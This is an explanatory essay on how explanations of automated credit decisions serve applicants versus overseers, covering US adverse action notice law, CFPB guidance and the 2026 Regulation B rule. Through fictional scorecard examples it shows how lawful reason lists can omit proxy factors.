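# Do AI explanations written to help the affected person hide what overseers need to see?

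## Who reads an explanation, and what does each reader need?

Lenders, insurers and employers now leave many decisions about people partly or wholly to statistical models. An explanation of such a decision is a usually brief account of what led the model to its output. The model may use dozens of features (inputs such as income or the share of a credit card limit in use), and few people want a letter that goes through them all, so the lender picks a few. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call the result a "feature-highlighting explanation" because it points to some features and withholds the rest. Companies like this format partly because it keeps the full model secret and still appears to satisfy the law. Which features an explanation should include depends on who will read it and what they will use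 it for.

When a lender rejects a loan application because of a model's score, the applicant wants to know what to do next, such as whether to pay down a card, wait six months or apply elsewhere. A regulator reviewing the same decision wants to know whether the lender used a *disallowed factor*, meaning a characteristic it may not consider, such as race or religion. The developer who built the model wants to know whether it works as intended, for instance whether a heavily weighted feature reflects a real pattern in repayment or a quirk of the training data. The applicant is the *affected person*, the person the decision is about. The regulator and the developer are both *overseers*, meaning anyone responsible for checking the decision maker or the model.

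### Interpretable to whom

Machine learning researchers were slow to include the reader in their definitions of interpretability. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without naming who has to interpret it. They sort the people around a system into six roles and use a loan application as one of their examples. Applicants want to understand the decision so that they can challenge or change it. Examiners audit or investigate the system. Creators want to improve its performance, which may mean making it more accurate, efficient or safe, or less biased. These aims can conflict, since a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. That fear gives the lender a reason to keep explanations short even if it has nothing to hide from a regulator.

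Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a particular person if that person does not know all the elements of it that are relevant to explaining it. Zednik's example is a loan-risk system that takes in income, date of birth and home address. The applicant needs to know which factors contributed to the result, such as a low income. The examiner needs to find out whether the system has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk. The engineer needs to know which variables inside the model carry the input to the output, because a fault that the examiner has found is hard to repair without them. Zednik holds that many accounts of the same system can be equally legitimate without being equally useful to a given person.

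Zednik puts the applicant and the examiner in the same class. Both ask why the system did what it did, in terms of facts about people such as income or birthplace, and only the engineer has to look inside it. A more familiar view is that overseers need what customers need, but in greater technical depth. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, summarizes guidance for insurance supervisors that takes this view, under which auditors and supervisors will require more comprehensive technical information than policyholders. Often they will, but for finding discrimination, the applicant and the regulator differ less in how much detail they can absorb than in which fact they need. The regulator may need to know that a foreign birthplace raised the risk score, which is hardly technical and which any customer could understand.

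Readers also differ in how many decisions they care about. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign *local* explanations, which cover one decision, mainly to individual customers, and *global* explanations, which cover the model's behavior in general, to developers, validators and regulators. They add that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences.

In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) used a public dataset on home equity credit lines to produce different explanations for four audiences. Applicants got several alternative sets of changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, and the method found suggestions for 99 percent of the people in the test data. Regulators got a way to investigate fairness and a stress test for extreme conditions. Data scientists got one or two simple rules that account for 70 to 72 percent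 of the dataset, and loan companies got the features behind each prediction. The applicant's list of changes can't replace the regulator's fairness check and wasn't designed to. Davis and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the public data are too limited to settle a regulator's questions.

In the organizations studied in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), most explanation tools helped engineers debug their own models and did not reach the people whom the models affected. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a similar division of interests, in which developers want explanations for debugging, while regulators and auditors may demand ones that demonstrate compliance.

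Applicants, though, can need evidence as well as advice. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) separates three things an affected person can get from an explanation: understanding, grounds for contesting the decision, and guidance on how to reverse it. Someone who learns that a model counted their age against them cannot change their age but can take the fact to court, so they need the same information as a regulator. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), the short notices that US law requires creditors to send are likewise supposed to reveal discrimination, expose errors in the applicant's data and show the applicant how to get a better result.

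### What counted, and what to change

*Recourse* is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing something they can change. A *recourse explanation* cites factors that the lender chose because changing them would alter the decision. It often takes the form of a *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision, such as an extra $5,000 of income. But not every counterfactual explanation offers recourse. "You would have got the loan if you were under 50" offers none, because age is an *immutable feature*, one that the person cannot change.

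Sometimes a person has no recourse, meaning that no change open to them would reverse an adverse decision. Such a decision is called a *fixed prediction*. Cheon and colleagues build a toy case from two yes-or-no features, being at least 60 years old and having savings of at least 60,000. On their made-up repayment records, the most accurate model approves only people who are under 60 and have the savings. A 65-year-old applicant will therefore be refused however much they save.

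*Feature attribution* scores how much each feature contributed to one output, whether or not anyone can change that feature. The two best-known methods are SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over the different orders in which the features could enter the calculation, and LIME, which fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the case. Cheon and colleagues report that lenders commonly put the top-scoring features in the letter to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues distinguish telling applicants what counted against them, which is closer to a justification, from telling them what to change, which is closer to advice. The two lists can overlap, but they don't have to.

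### Three ways to fail a reader

The most obvious way an explanation can fail is by being false, as when a lender writes "income too low" to an applicant whose income raised the score. *Faithfulness* is the usual word for how accurately an explanation represents what the model did, and the standard methods do not guarantee it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that attributions can misrepresent the model's actual decision, that small changes in the data can produce drastically different explanations, and that a misleading explanation can look plausible. Explanations in which every sentence is true are harder cases, because a tester with access to the model can at least check a false statement against it.

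An explanation can be true but incomplete. Suppose a lender offers to list the main factors behind a loan refusal, then lists three real factors but omits the largest. Every short explanation leaves something out, but this one is at fault because it omits something the lender offered to include. It may be hard to say how much is missing because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

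An explanation can also be complete for only one reader. An applicant who asked what to change and received sound advice has what they asked for, but an overseer reading the same letter may be missing the one fact that matters. Barocas and colleagues warned early on that counterfactual explanations "might conceal that a decision largely hinged on immutable characteristics like race", because they focus on the features that are easiest to change. They add that the applicant may come away believing that the outcome depended on things under their own control. The advice can therefore mislead the applicant too, even if every statement in it is true.

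Whether an explanation is complete can depend on the heading above it. "Lower card utilization would have got you the loan" is complete under "What you can do" but may be badly incomplete under "Why we refused you". An incomplete list of factors needs more room or a better rule for selecting them. If the explanation is already complete for the applicant, lengthening it may only make it worse for them, and the overseer needs a separate source.

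European law already has a limited version of that second channel. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to an intelligible account of which personal data the firm used and how, and it may be appropriate to add how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the firm believes the account would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. This requirement applies only when the firm claims something is confidential, so it doesn't cover facts the firm left out because the customer had no use for them.

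### A fictional refusal

This example and its numbers are fictional. A lender uses a *scorecard*, an old and simple kind of credit model that gives points for each feature and adds them up. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 100. One applicant's scores are below, with the average for applicants at the pass mark in brackets.

| Feature | Applicant's points (average at the pass mark) | Difference |
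|---|---|---|
| Postcode group | 5 (25) | −20 |
| Card utilization | 14 (22) | −8 |
| Recent inquiries | 7 (12) | −5 |
| Length of credit history | 9 (13) | −4 |
| Time in job | 5 (8) | −3 |
| Income | 52 (20) | +32 |
| **Total** | **92 (100)** | **−8** |

Card utilization is the share of the available card limit that the applicant is using, and recent inquiries are checks on the credit file by other lenders. The applicant falls behind by 40 points on five features, makes up 32 on income, and ends 8 short, so the lender refuses the loan. With average postcode points and everything else unchanged, the total would be 112, comfortably enough for approval.

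Nobody has to dislike a neighborhood for its postcode to earn 5 points. In a conventional scorecard, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe it, the analyst sorts past borrowers into categories and gives each category a *weight of evidence*. In symbols:

$$\text{WoE} = \ln\frac{\text{category's share of defaulters}}{\text{category's share of non-defaulters}}$$

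Suppose a postcode group held 20 percent of past defaulters and 10 percent of the borrowers who repaid. Its weight of evidence is ln(20/10), or about 0.69. A coefficient that the analyst fits to the data converts this value into a contribution to the score, so everyone who lives there loses points, however good their own record.

The brackets matter as much as the points, because 5 is low only in comparison with another figure. The official commentary on the US credit rules suggests comparing an applicant with the average of applicants at or just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. The choice of comparison can change which factor ranks first. Sudjianto and Burakov simulate an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and card utilization of 53 percent. Under the same model, delinquency accounts for the largest part of the gap when the applicant is compared with a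 broad sample of those who narrowly passed, but revolving credit does when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and an average utilization of 27 percent. In the fictional table, the comparison stays fixed and the postcode ranks first by a wide margin.

Now suppose the postcode is a *proxy* for ethnicity, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a disallowed factor. It is a proxy here because members of one ethnic group live mostly in the low-scoring areas. The Massachusetts Attorney General disputed a similar feature in an *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest Operations. The feature was the loan default rate of the applicant's college, which had its own subscore. The state alleged that it penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denies the allegations.

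The 20-point gap gives the developer a reason to examine how the postcode groups were formed. It gives the regulator only a lead, because the table does not show who lives where, or whether the postcode predicts repayment for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. Neither can investigate further without knowing how heavily the postcode counted. The applicant can do little with that information, since hardly anyone moves house to get a loan, but average points for card utilization alone would raise the total to exactly 100.

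A lender that wants to be helpful therefore has a good reason to write about the card and leave out the postcode. This hides the postcode from an applicant who has only the letter. An overseer who has the table can see the gap whatever the letter contains, so whether the postcode is hidden from overseers depends on whether they have anything besides the letter, and on whether the rules for writing it would have let the lender leave the postcode out.

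## What must a US credit denial notice say, and why?

A US lender could not lawfully send the applicant in the fictional example a letter that cites only card utilization. A creditor that refuses credit because of a score must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, and this applicant fell further behind on postcode than on any other feature. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, imposes this duty, which Congress added after the act took effect.

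### From a ban to a duty to explain

Congress passed ECOA on October 28, 1974, at first to stop lenders from discriminating against women. The original law covered only discrimination based on sex or marital status, according to the historical notes to *Scope of prohibition*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the act's central ban. The law took effect a year later and did not give applicants a right to an explanation.

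The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights to US credit law's list of disallowed factors, or "prohibited bases". They also gave applicants a right to the "specific reasons" for an *adverse action*, which means refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing account, or refusing to lend on substantially the terms requested. A creditor must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the decision is adverse, the creditor must either give the reasons or notify the applicant of the right to ask for them. An applicant who receives only the notice of that right has 60 days to ask, and the creditor then has 30 days to answer. Lenders usually call the letter an *adverse action notice*.

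Under a special rule for age, a creditor may use it in a statistically sound scoring system as long as the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lawful score can therefore include a feature that nobody can change, and a young applicant may lose points for it.

Congress left the details to the Federal Reserve Board, which had to rewrite Regulation B, the rule it had already written to implement the 1974 act. Koon (1977), a Denver lawyer, observed that the new version arrived before creditors had adjusted to the old one. It took effect on March 23, 1977, together with the wider list of disallowed factors and the duty to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took over from the Board on July 21, 2011, as it recorded in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The regulation has an official interpretation, whose numbered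 comments contain most of the practical rules about what a letter must include.

### Deterring lenders and teaching applicants

Supporters of the 1976 bill gave two main reasons for making creditors explain themselves. Both appear in a memo of March 12, 1976, in the White House's file on the bill, *H.R. 6516* (1976), in which the general counsel of the Office of Consumer Affairs urged President Ford to sign. The general counsel argued that creditors who have to explain their decisions "will have an incentive" to judge applicants only on relevant criteria, and that applicants who know why a creditor refused them can make better use of their existing right to see and correct their credit file. Critics in Congress had objected mostly to the cost of the letters. The general counsel answered that nearly all of these creditors already had to send notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so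 adding the reasons would cost almost nothing.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB quotes the Senate committee's report, which called the notice "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination. The committee also wanted the notice to educate applicants, so they could improve their credit standing or correct the creditor if it had relied on bad information. It expected some benefit to competition as well. Federal appeals courts cited the same two aims, preventing discrimination and educating applicants, in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983) and *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004). The judges in *Treadway* said that creditors have less reason to discriminate when they know they will have to explain their decisions.

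The notice can deter a lender from using postcode even if no regulator reads the letters, because staff designing the scorecard know that the word would appear on thousands of refusals. This works only if the lender can't choose which true reasons to print. A lender free to choose would list card utilization and recent inquiries, so its staff could include postcode in the scorecard without worrying that applicants would see it.

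A notice meant to educate applicants can leave out much more than one meant to deter discrimination. An applicant who wants to qualify next year loses little if the letter omits a factor they can't change, and may do better with two useful items than with five. In the fictional case, the best lesson is probably to pay down the card balance. A letter designed only to teach would start with that and might stop there, while one designed to deter discrimination would have to start with the postcode.

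A list confined to things the applicant can change would be too narrow even for the applicant's own benefit, because the applicant also needs to correct mistakes, which the Senate committee treated as part of education. If the lender has the wrong address on file, the applicant needs to see "postcode" in the letter to catch the error.

### What has to be in the letter

Regulation B requires the notice to be specific and to name the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. A creditor can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score, since either statement could appear in any denial notice.

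The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. A creditor that used a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial. It must list such a factor, for example "age of automobile", even when the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

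Similar rules cover other ways of deciding. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason. Some lenders score an application and then pass it to a loan officer. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses credit, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, not from the scoring stage.

These rules suit the deterrent purpose because they tie the letter to the decision rather than to what would help the applicant. Barocas and colleagues distinguish between telling applicants what counted and telling them what to change, and the required list covers what counted. No comment limits the reasons to things the applicant can change, and a creditor may not drop a principal reason because the applicant can't act on it. A creditor may add advice, but not in place of the list.

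Two other comments give creditors more freedom. The creditor "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most applicants will guess that the period was too short, but they may not be able to interpret "type of occupation", because they have no way of telling which occupations score better. In the fictional case, the letter could list "postcode" without giving the applicant's points, the average, or how the lender grouped the areas. This would teach the applicant little. It would give an overseer a factor to investigate, but neither its weight nor the reason for including it.

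The other comment concerns the number of reasons. The regulation doesn't set one, but the interpretation advises that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant", and in practice letters give about four. That advice is only about what helps the applicant, and an overseer might find the fifth reason more helpful than the other four. The comment doesn't prevent creditors from giving a fifth reason, nor does it permit them to drop a principal reason to stop at four. But the interpretation sets no threshold for calling a factor "principal" and allows several methods of ranking factors, so creditors have some discretion over where the list ends.

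Regulation B also includes sample letters, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One has a checklist of 23 common reasons and a line for "other". Another, for lenders that use credit scoring, lists four example reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and number of recent inquiries. The samples are optional, and ticking the closest reason on the checklist is not enough if that reason is inaccurate. A lender that counts only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references", because the broader phrase would lead the applicant to seek a reference from a finance company, which the lender would ignore.

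Every sample refusal letter ends by listing the disallowed factors and the name and address of the federal agency responsible for that creditor. One sample also advises applicants who suspect discrimination to contact the agency. Because the letter goes to the applicant, an overseer will see it only if the applicant passes it on or the overseer asks the lender for it. In the 1976 amendments, Congress preserved the ability of courts and agencies to order a creditor to disclose its lending standards in a proceeding, which can yield far more evidence than the four phrases in a letter.

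### Principal reasons and key factors

Many letters contain a second, similar list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must disclose the score and the *key factors* that lowered it. People often confuse the two requirements, which probably contributes to the idea that the law caps credit-denial reasons at four.

| | Principal reasons (ECOA) | Key factors (FCRA) |
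|---|---|---|
| What they explain | The creditor's decision | A credit score used in the decision |
| Who must give them | Creditors | Anyone who takes adverse action using a credit score, including employers, landlords and insurers |
| How many | No fixed limit; more than four "not likely to be helpful" | At most four, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them |
| Order | No rule in the interpretation | By size of effect on the score |

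The FCRA limit is firm, but the ECOA figure is advice. The FCRA's key factors also explain a credit score, whereas ECOA's principal reasons explain the lender's decision. Suppose the fictional lender had combined a score bought from a credit bureau with its own scorecard, and only the scorecard used postcode. Its list of key factors could then be accurate, complete and in the right order without mentioning postcode. Under the official interpretation, listing key factors does not satisfy the duty to give principal reasons. Nor does merely stating that the lender used a credit report. If the lender refused the applicant because of late payments in that report, it has to name the late payments.

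### Complex models

The interpretation's suggested methods for identifying principal reasons date from 1982, when a score was typically a sum of points. Modern machine learning models can combine hundreds of inputs in ways their developers can't easily trace, so lenders began to ask how they could name the reasons for a refusal.

The CFPB gave its first substantial answer in a 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*. Its staff noted that some 26 million American adults had no credit record, and hoped that AI would let lenders assess more of them. They acknowledged that uncertainty about the notice rules might be slowing adoption, but reassured lenders that the existing framework had "built-in flexibility". For example, creditors need not explain how or why a factor counted, or how it relates to creditworthiness, and they need not keep to any standard list of reasons. Staff also invited lenders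 to try out new kinds of disclosure under CFPB programs that offered some legal protection. They listed the problems that were still open, which were how to select the principal reasons, how accurate explanation methods are for deep learning, and how to describe unfamiliar data in words a consumer would understand.

The archived post now opens with a disclaimer that calls the text "incomplete" and refers readers to Circular 2022-03, which the CFPB issued under new leadership on May 26, 2022. In the circular, the CFPB said that creditors must give specific reasons even when their algorithm is too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. A creditor's failure to understand its own model is no defense, and a creditor may not use a model if that means it can't provide accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB said that creditors who rely on explanation methods that approximate a model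 after the fact must be able to validate the approximation, and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. Much of what lenders do with SHAP and LIME is this kind of approximation.

The regulation did not change between the post and the circular, and both cite the same comment about factors whose relevance is unclear. In 2020 CFPB staff presented the comment as permission, writing that a creditor "may disclose" a factor with no obvious link to creditworthiness. In 2022 the agency quoted the comment's own wording, under which the creditor "must disclose" the actual reasons even in that case. The later reading is better because the comment only spares the lender from justifying a strange factor to the applicant, and the lender still has to name it.

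The CFPB issued a second circular, 2023-03, on September 19, 2023, and it appeared in the Federal Register the following April. It says that a lender using a complex model cannot rely on the checklist in the sample forms unless the items are specific and accurate (CFPB, 2024). If an algorithm scores someone lower because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender believes that profession matters only because it predicts income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of establishment or its location. In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

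The profession example shows how a notice can hide a proxy. A lender might write "income" when the model used profession, because income is what the lender thinks it is measuring, and it sounds like something the applicant could improve. But profession may be strongly associated with sex or national origin. A lender that translates its model's features into the concepts behind them can therefore make the letter easier to understand while hiding the proxy. The CFPB pointed out that specificity matters more because creditors need not explain how a factor works, so the applicant is told only its name. It also cautioned that naming a factor accurately does not make it lawful to use.

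In its 2023 circular, the CFPB described the notice as a tool to "prevent and identify" discrimination. Identifying discrimination is a more ambitious goal than deterring it, which is what the Office of Consumer Affairs had in mind in 1976. The prospect of writing down a reason may deter a lender, but someone has to read the reasons and recognize what they mean to identify discrimination.

In May 2025, after another change of leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars. This had little legal effect, because such circulars are policy statements that impose no requirements on lenders. The duties they described come from the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation, which still require specific reasons and accurate factors and prohibit leaving out a principal one. But lenders lost the agency's most explicit account of how these duties apply to machine learning, and some indication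 of what the agency would pursue. The disclaimer on the 2020 post still refers readers to one of the withdrawn circulars.

### The 2026 rule

The CFPB made the larger change, to the rules on discrimination itself, in its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule was published in the Federal Register on April 22, 2026, and has been in force since July 21.

Until then Regulation B recognized two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a prohibited factor. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule has worse results for a protected group. The legal test for disparate impact was the *effects test*, which the Supreme Court had developed in employment cases. Under that test, a practice with such results could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need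 that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way.

The 2026 rule removes the effects test and states that ECOA does not provide for it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, sets out the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Disparate treatment remains illegal. Using a neutral factor as a proxy remains illegal only if someone "designed or applied" it intending to favor or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programs aimed at disadvantaged groups. It does not change the section on adverse action notices.

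The CFPB argues that the statute's words do not support disparate impact claims, and that matching the statute matters more than any reliance on the old regulation. NCLC replies that for 50 years regulators and courts had read the act to allow such claims, and that Congress amended it repeatedly without objecting. It adds that the Supreme Court had already read the phrase "on the basis of," which the act uses, to cover unintended effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's briefing, calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. Two lawsuits against the rule may settle that. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in the federal court in Washington, and that the National Urban League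 and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on October 29, 2026. It is a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs in the second suit. State laws, and the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, may still cover disparate impact.

The lender in the fictional example must still list "postcode" in its letter, but that disclosure is now less useful to a federal overseer. Under the old regulation, an examiner could start building a case by finding that postcode weighed heavily in decisions and mainly disadvantaged one ethnic group. The lender would then have had to justify its use of postcode by showing a business need. Under the CFPB's current interpretation, the examiner also needs evidence of what the lender intended, which is more likely to be in emails and design documents than in even a complete list of factors.

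The change probably also weakens the deterrent. A lender that must print "postcode" on every refusal has less to fear from doing so if federal regulators will treat an unintended disparity as lawful. Applicants learn as much from the letter as they did before. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress on the rule, the CFPB acknowledged that some consumers may face reduced legal protections. The CFPB also expected lenders' compliance costs to fall, but lacked the data to estimate by how much.

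A separate rule of May 1, 2026, reduces what lenders must report to overseers. Under an earlier version of the small-business part of Regulation B, lenders were to report their reasons for refusing applications to the CFPB as part of a wider data collection. The CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* lists denial reasons among the data that the new rule eliminated from that collection. Small businesses can still get the reasons from the lender.

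## Can a lawful list of reasons leave out the factor that mattered?

A lender must disclose its principal reasons, but it has to identify them itself. For decisions based on a score, the CFPB's official interpretation describes two methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may use any other method that gives "substantially similar" results to either, but the interpretation doesn't define that phrase. Barocas and colleagues found it unclear whether lenders use the two official methods.

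The fictional points table already makes the pass-mark comparison. The largest shortfall is the 20 points on postcode. Income is not a reason, because the applicant scored well above the average. A lender that gives four reasons would therefore write:

- Postcode
- Card utilization
- Recent inquiries
- Length of credit history

Only time in job drops off the list, and an overseer who saw the letter would know where to start looking. The rule works here because the scorecard has one postcode feature, adds up its points, and compares the applicant with people who mostly live elsewhere. An honest lender might change any of these three conditions for ordinary reasons.

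### When the disallowed factor is not an input

An overseer cares about the postcode because it is a proxy for ethnicity. But the letter may list only scored factors, and the scorecard has no ethnicity feature, so the letter can be accurate and still give no hint of the connection.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the duty to explain mainly deters direct disparate treatment. A lender that counted ethnicity against someone would have to admit it or lie. If a lender's model produces the same refusals through permitted features, the lender has nothing more to disclose.

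A feature can carry information about an outcome even if it has no direct effect on it. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of installment debt on default. Among a sample of refused applicants, the average evidence of default they attributed to installment debt fell only from 0.129 to 0.116 on their scale, because the debt was still correlated with other signs of financial stress. A postcode could predict default in the same indirect way, and the points table would look no different.

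An overseer might guess the connection when the model has a single postcode feature, but guessing gets harder with more inputs. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), examiners found auto lenders whose models used more than a thousand input variables, many of them new to credit scoring. The examiners saw a risk that lenders could not effectively monitor whether variables acted as proxies, alone or in combination. Some lenders had identified in their own tests the inputs that best predicted prohibited characteristics, and kept using them without evidence of a clear business justification. An overseer needs that finding, but the notice rules did not require the lenders to put it in a letter.

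### When many small inputs share the effect

Suppose the developer replaces the postcode feature with ten features that describe the area, such as local house prices, the share of renters and the distance to the nearest bank branch. Each lowers the applicant's score by 2 points. The total is still 92, and the area still lowers it by 20 points.

| Factor | Shortfall | Place with one postcode feature | Place with ten area features |
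|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode or area | 20, or ten times 2 | 1 | Not listed |
| Card utilization | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Recent inquiries | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Time in job | 3 | Not listed | 4 |

The four reasons are now utilization, inquiries, credit history and time in job. All four describe the applicant's own record, and together they take off 20 points, the same as the area, which the letter no longer mentions. Seven equal features would be enough to keep the area off the list, rather than ten. Each would take off just under 2.9 points, which is less than time in job does. With six, each would take off 3.3 points, and one of them would appear as the fourth reason.

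The lender could argue that none of the ten inputs was a principal reason, which is true of each one individually. The official interpretation refers to "factors" but does not specify whether ten related inputs count as ten factors or one.

Developers often create such inputs unintentionally. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, observe that automated feature selection encourages modelers to include many predictors, some of which overlap. Developers also commonly split a category such as race into yes-or-no columns, one per value, when preparing data. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, had to add these columns back together to estimate race's total influence on a prediction. A lender that split postcode groups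 this way and ranked each column separately could understate their combined weight.

### When the label gives no size or direction

The letter gives no points, so in the original notice only the order suggests that "postcode", at 20 points, mattered more than "length of credit history", at 4. The differences can be much larger. In one worked example from Nair and colleagues, the age of the credit file accounts for 59 percent of the gap between a refused applicant and an approved profile, inquiries for 36 percent, balances for 4 percent and utilization for half a percent. The researchers treat only the first two as important. A lender that listed all four would include utilization alongside a factor with more than a hundred times its effect.

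A bare label also leaves out the direction. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to favor people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. An applicant told only "length of employment" can't tell whether theirs was too short or too long.

A notice can name the right factor and still sometimes leave readers with the wrong idea of how it counted. One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants has a credit file more than 24 years old. Compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, whose files average under seven years, only two groups of features count against this applicant, recent delinquency and file age. An accurate notice could therefore list "length of credit history". The applicant's history was too long, because the simulation deliberately makes young files less risky for people who use much of their credit limit, but almost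 everyone reading the notice would assume it was too short. Sudjianto and Burakov do not suggest that long histories are generally bad.

The direction matters to an overseer because older people tend to have longer credit histories. Someone checking for age discrimination would take that label as a sign that the model disadvantages young people, but in this case the model counted a long history against the applicant.

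A developer can prevent many such surprises by forcing a feature to count in only one direction, a constraint called *monotonicity*. Nair and colleagues recommend it for credit models. On their simulated data for 50,000 customers, a neural network with this constraint on six of ten features ranked new cases by risk slightly better than one without it (0.797 against 0.787, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The constraint makes "length of credit history" easier to interpret but doesn't show how much that feature counted.

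### When factors count only in combination

On a scorecard, moving from 5 postcode points to 25 adds 20 to the total, regardless of what else is in the application. Many machine learning models have *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a high card balance might matter only for someone with a short credit history. There is then more than one reasonable answer to how much the balance lowered the applicant's score.

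Nair and colleagues answer it with a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. The lender chooses an approved profile as a reference and replaces its values with the applicant's, one factor at a time, noting how much each replacement changes the predicted risk. The amounts can depend on the order, so the lender repeats the exercise for every possible order and takes each factor's average. With two factors, the contribution of factor 1 is

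$$E_1 = \tfrac12\left[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\right] + \tfrac12\left[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\right]$$

where *f* is the predicted risk, *D* marks the declined applicant's values and *A* the approved profile's. Nair and colleagues measure risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The contributions always add up to the whole gap between the two profiles. Without interactions the two brackets are equal, so on the fictional scorecard the method returns the plain shortfalls and the same four reasons.

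This version, called *Baseline Shapley*, uses one chosen reference, whereas the better-known SHAP method averages over the data. In the notice, the lender names the factors with the largest contributions. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

Shanklin and colleagues show how a lawful list of reasons can leave out a factor that mattered. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. If the short history is counted first, it adds nothing and utilization then adds 4. If utilization is counted first, the amounts are reversed. Each therefore averages 2, less than delinquency or inquiries.

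| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help more. If the lender had the wrong utilization figure on file, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. A notice with four reasons could list every factor in this example, but adding two more independent factors worth over 2 each would push the same two off the list again.

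The same arithmetic can hide a proxy. Suppose the model penalizes a postcode only when the applicant also has high utilization. If postcode replaces the short credit history, it contributes 2 and drops off the list, even though the same applicant would have had a much lower predicted risk with a different postcode.

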